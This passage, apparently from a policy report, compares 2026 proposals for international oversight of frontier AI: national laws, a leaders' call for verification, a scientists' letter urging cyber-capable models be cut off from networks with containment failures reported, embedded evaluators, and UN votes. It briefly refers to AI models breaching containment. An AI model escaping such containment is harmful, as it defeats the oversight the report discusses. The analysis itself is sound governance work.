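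The laws also differ in scope. Most duties fall on companies that deploy or buy AI, or on platforms and financial firms that a regulator already supervised for other reasons. Four in five of the responsible authorities had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so the authorities usually have to wait until somebody misuses a system before they can act.

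Countries are hard to compare by checklist because similar laws can apply to different parties. Two countries may both require incident reports, but one law may apply to a hospital that uses a chatbot and the other to the company that trained it. A common standard would therefore have to define which models it covers and specify who must carry out each duty.

A combined model should probably also set different requirements for different countries. Schwab and colleagues point out that the jurisdictions they studied have to govern models from companies that those jurisdictions cannot license or tax. A country with frontier developers needs licences and tests. A country like B needs to check who rents its chips and whether its data centres are secure, and a country with neither mostly needs import rules and a way to report incidents. Some of the gaps the study found would then matter less, since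 nobody in those countries trains a frontier model. But the scarcity of binding law would still be a problem, even for the lighter duties.

Some requirements may spread without an international standard. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about the EU's influence. One side argues that a developer can train a single model and write fuller documents for its European customers. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that building a separate version for each market would cost too much. If both are right, an IAIO should focus on getting countries to agree on documents and disclosure, because developers have less commercial reason to harmonise those.

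The study is a working paper, and counting provisions gives a minor clause the same weight as an important one. The count also reflects what governments have written down, not how well they apply it. Still, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after using public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most were better at setting up institutions than at evaluating models or verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

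A Chinese research group led the writing of that assessment, and staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other Chinese companies contributed. One of the assessment's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the 2023 IAIO proposal. The assessment recommends that countries coordinate their verification so they can compare how well others keep their safety commitments. The Chinese government has not agreed to any such checks, but Chinese experts are willing to discuss them.

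Testing institutes need access to the models as well as skilled staff. Britain has one of the most experienced institutes, but the Trump administration stopped American laboratories from giving it early access to new models. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the administration lifted the block in October 2026. Any combined system in which countries rely on one another's testing would need a guarantee that governments will not block such access.

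Countries can pool some expertise without a new organisation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits the two governments to explore closer work between their AI institutes, including on testing and evaluation. Many poorer countries would need more than this. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 organisations and individuals submitted their priorities before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others chose safety. An IAIO that offered training and monitoring on request would therefore give many governments what they say they want most.

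### What the initiatives of 2026 would create

The governments, scientists and companies that proposed new safeguards in 2026 mostly avoided saying whether an international body should check countries or developers.

#### The leaders' call

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its first signatories were twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

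"Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors to developers, but it could equally mean helping national regulators check their own developers and compare the results, which would be closer to certification. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests inspections, but under agreements with states. The wording about capability thresholds would also fit a regime that adds inspections once a threshold is crossed, although the leaders wrote only that states would meet.

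Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any testing regime. Germany and the Netherlands signed, but Japan and South Korea, which also control important parts of the chip supply, were not among the original signatories.

The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticised the call as too hesitant. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told a news agency a global agreement would take years. He said the EU and the American government could already hold companies liable under existing AI and hacking laws. He is right that enforcement need not wait, but a country such as Australia would then have to rely on the EU and the US to act.

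#### The scientists' letter

On 13 October more than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a narrower international body. They recommended that organisations working with AI models capable of cyberattacks disconnect them from outside networks by default, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The body would standardise safer ways to give such models internet access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to it, and it would eventually publish them.

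This would be the weakest form of firm-level monitoring, because the body would receive developers' reports but send nobody to check them. National law would have to require the reports, so certification could help by making such a law a condition of the certificate. According to Arab48 (2026), Toby Walsh, an Australian signatory, compared the idea to how the aviation industry learns from crashes and said that sharing reports does not require every country to have the same regulations.

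Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign. According to CNA, he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. A register of failures could be useful even if he is right, since aviation accident investigators also mostly study engineering failures and human error.

#### Organisations and pledges that already exist

Several of the combinations need trained regulators. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July, could train them, though it does not check countries or developers itself.

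The White House accord of September goes further in overseeing companies, because they promised to use outside auditors, but it gives foreign governments no right to see the results.

Developers have also offered closer access. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would do work close to that of resident inspectors, but a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge. A certifying body could build on these pledges by requiring each home state to make such access compulsory and ensure that its regulator receives the findings.

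Altman and Amodei both spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents, while Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier AI. As reported there, neither proposal specifies whether the evaluators would be national or international.

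| Initiative | What an international body would do | Countries or developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Open |
| Scientists' letter | Set containment standards and keep a register of failures | Developers report, but nobody inspects them |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Help countries develop and use AI | Neither |
| White House accord | Nothing | Developers, through private auditors |
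| Embedded evaluators | Nothing yet | Developers, by their own consent |

#### Support at the United Nations

A new UN institution would need broad support, and support so far is mixed. The General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The American representative called the panel and the related dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

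A vote in November was much closer. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Norway voted against it only two months after launching the leaders' call. Canada, which also spoke for Australia, described its objections as mainly procedural, and the EU thought the draft prejudged a separate UN process. The vote therefore doesn't show that these countries oppose an international institution, but it does show how hard it is to agree on a UN text, even one that would give nobody the power to inspect a developer.

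Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second global dialogue, due in 2027. If they cannot afford to attend the talks, they probably cannot pay for a regulator that would pass an international assessment.

Shared incident reporting looks like the easiest place to begin, since the leaders, the scientists and Altman all asked for it. A group of willing countries could start it with a declaration, as Trager suggests for his standards body. They could postpone the choice between certification and inspections only for a while, because someone would eventually have to check whether a developer that reported no incidents had really had none.
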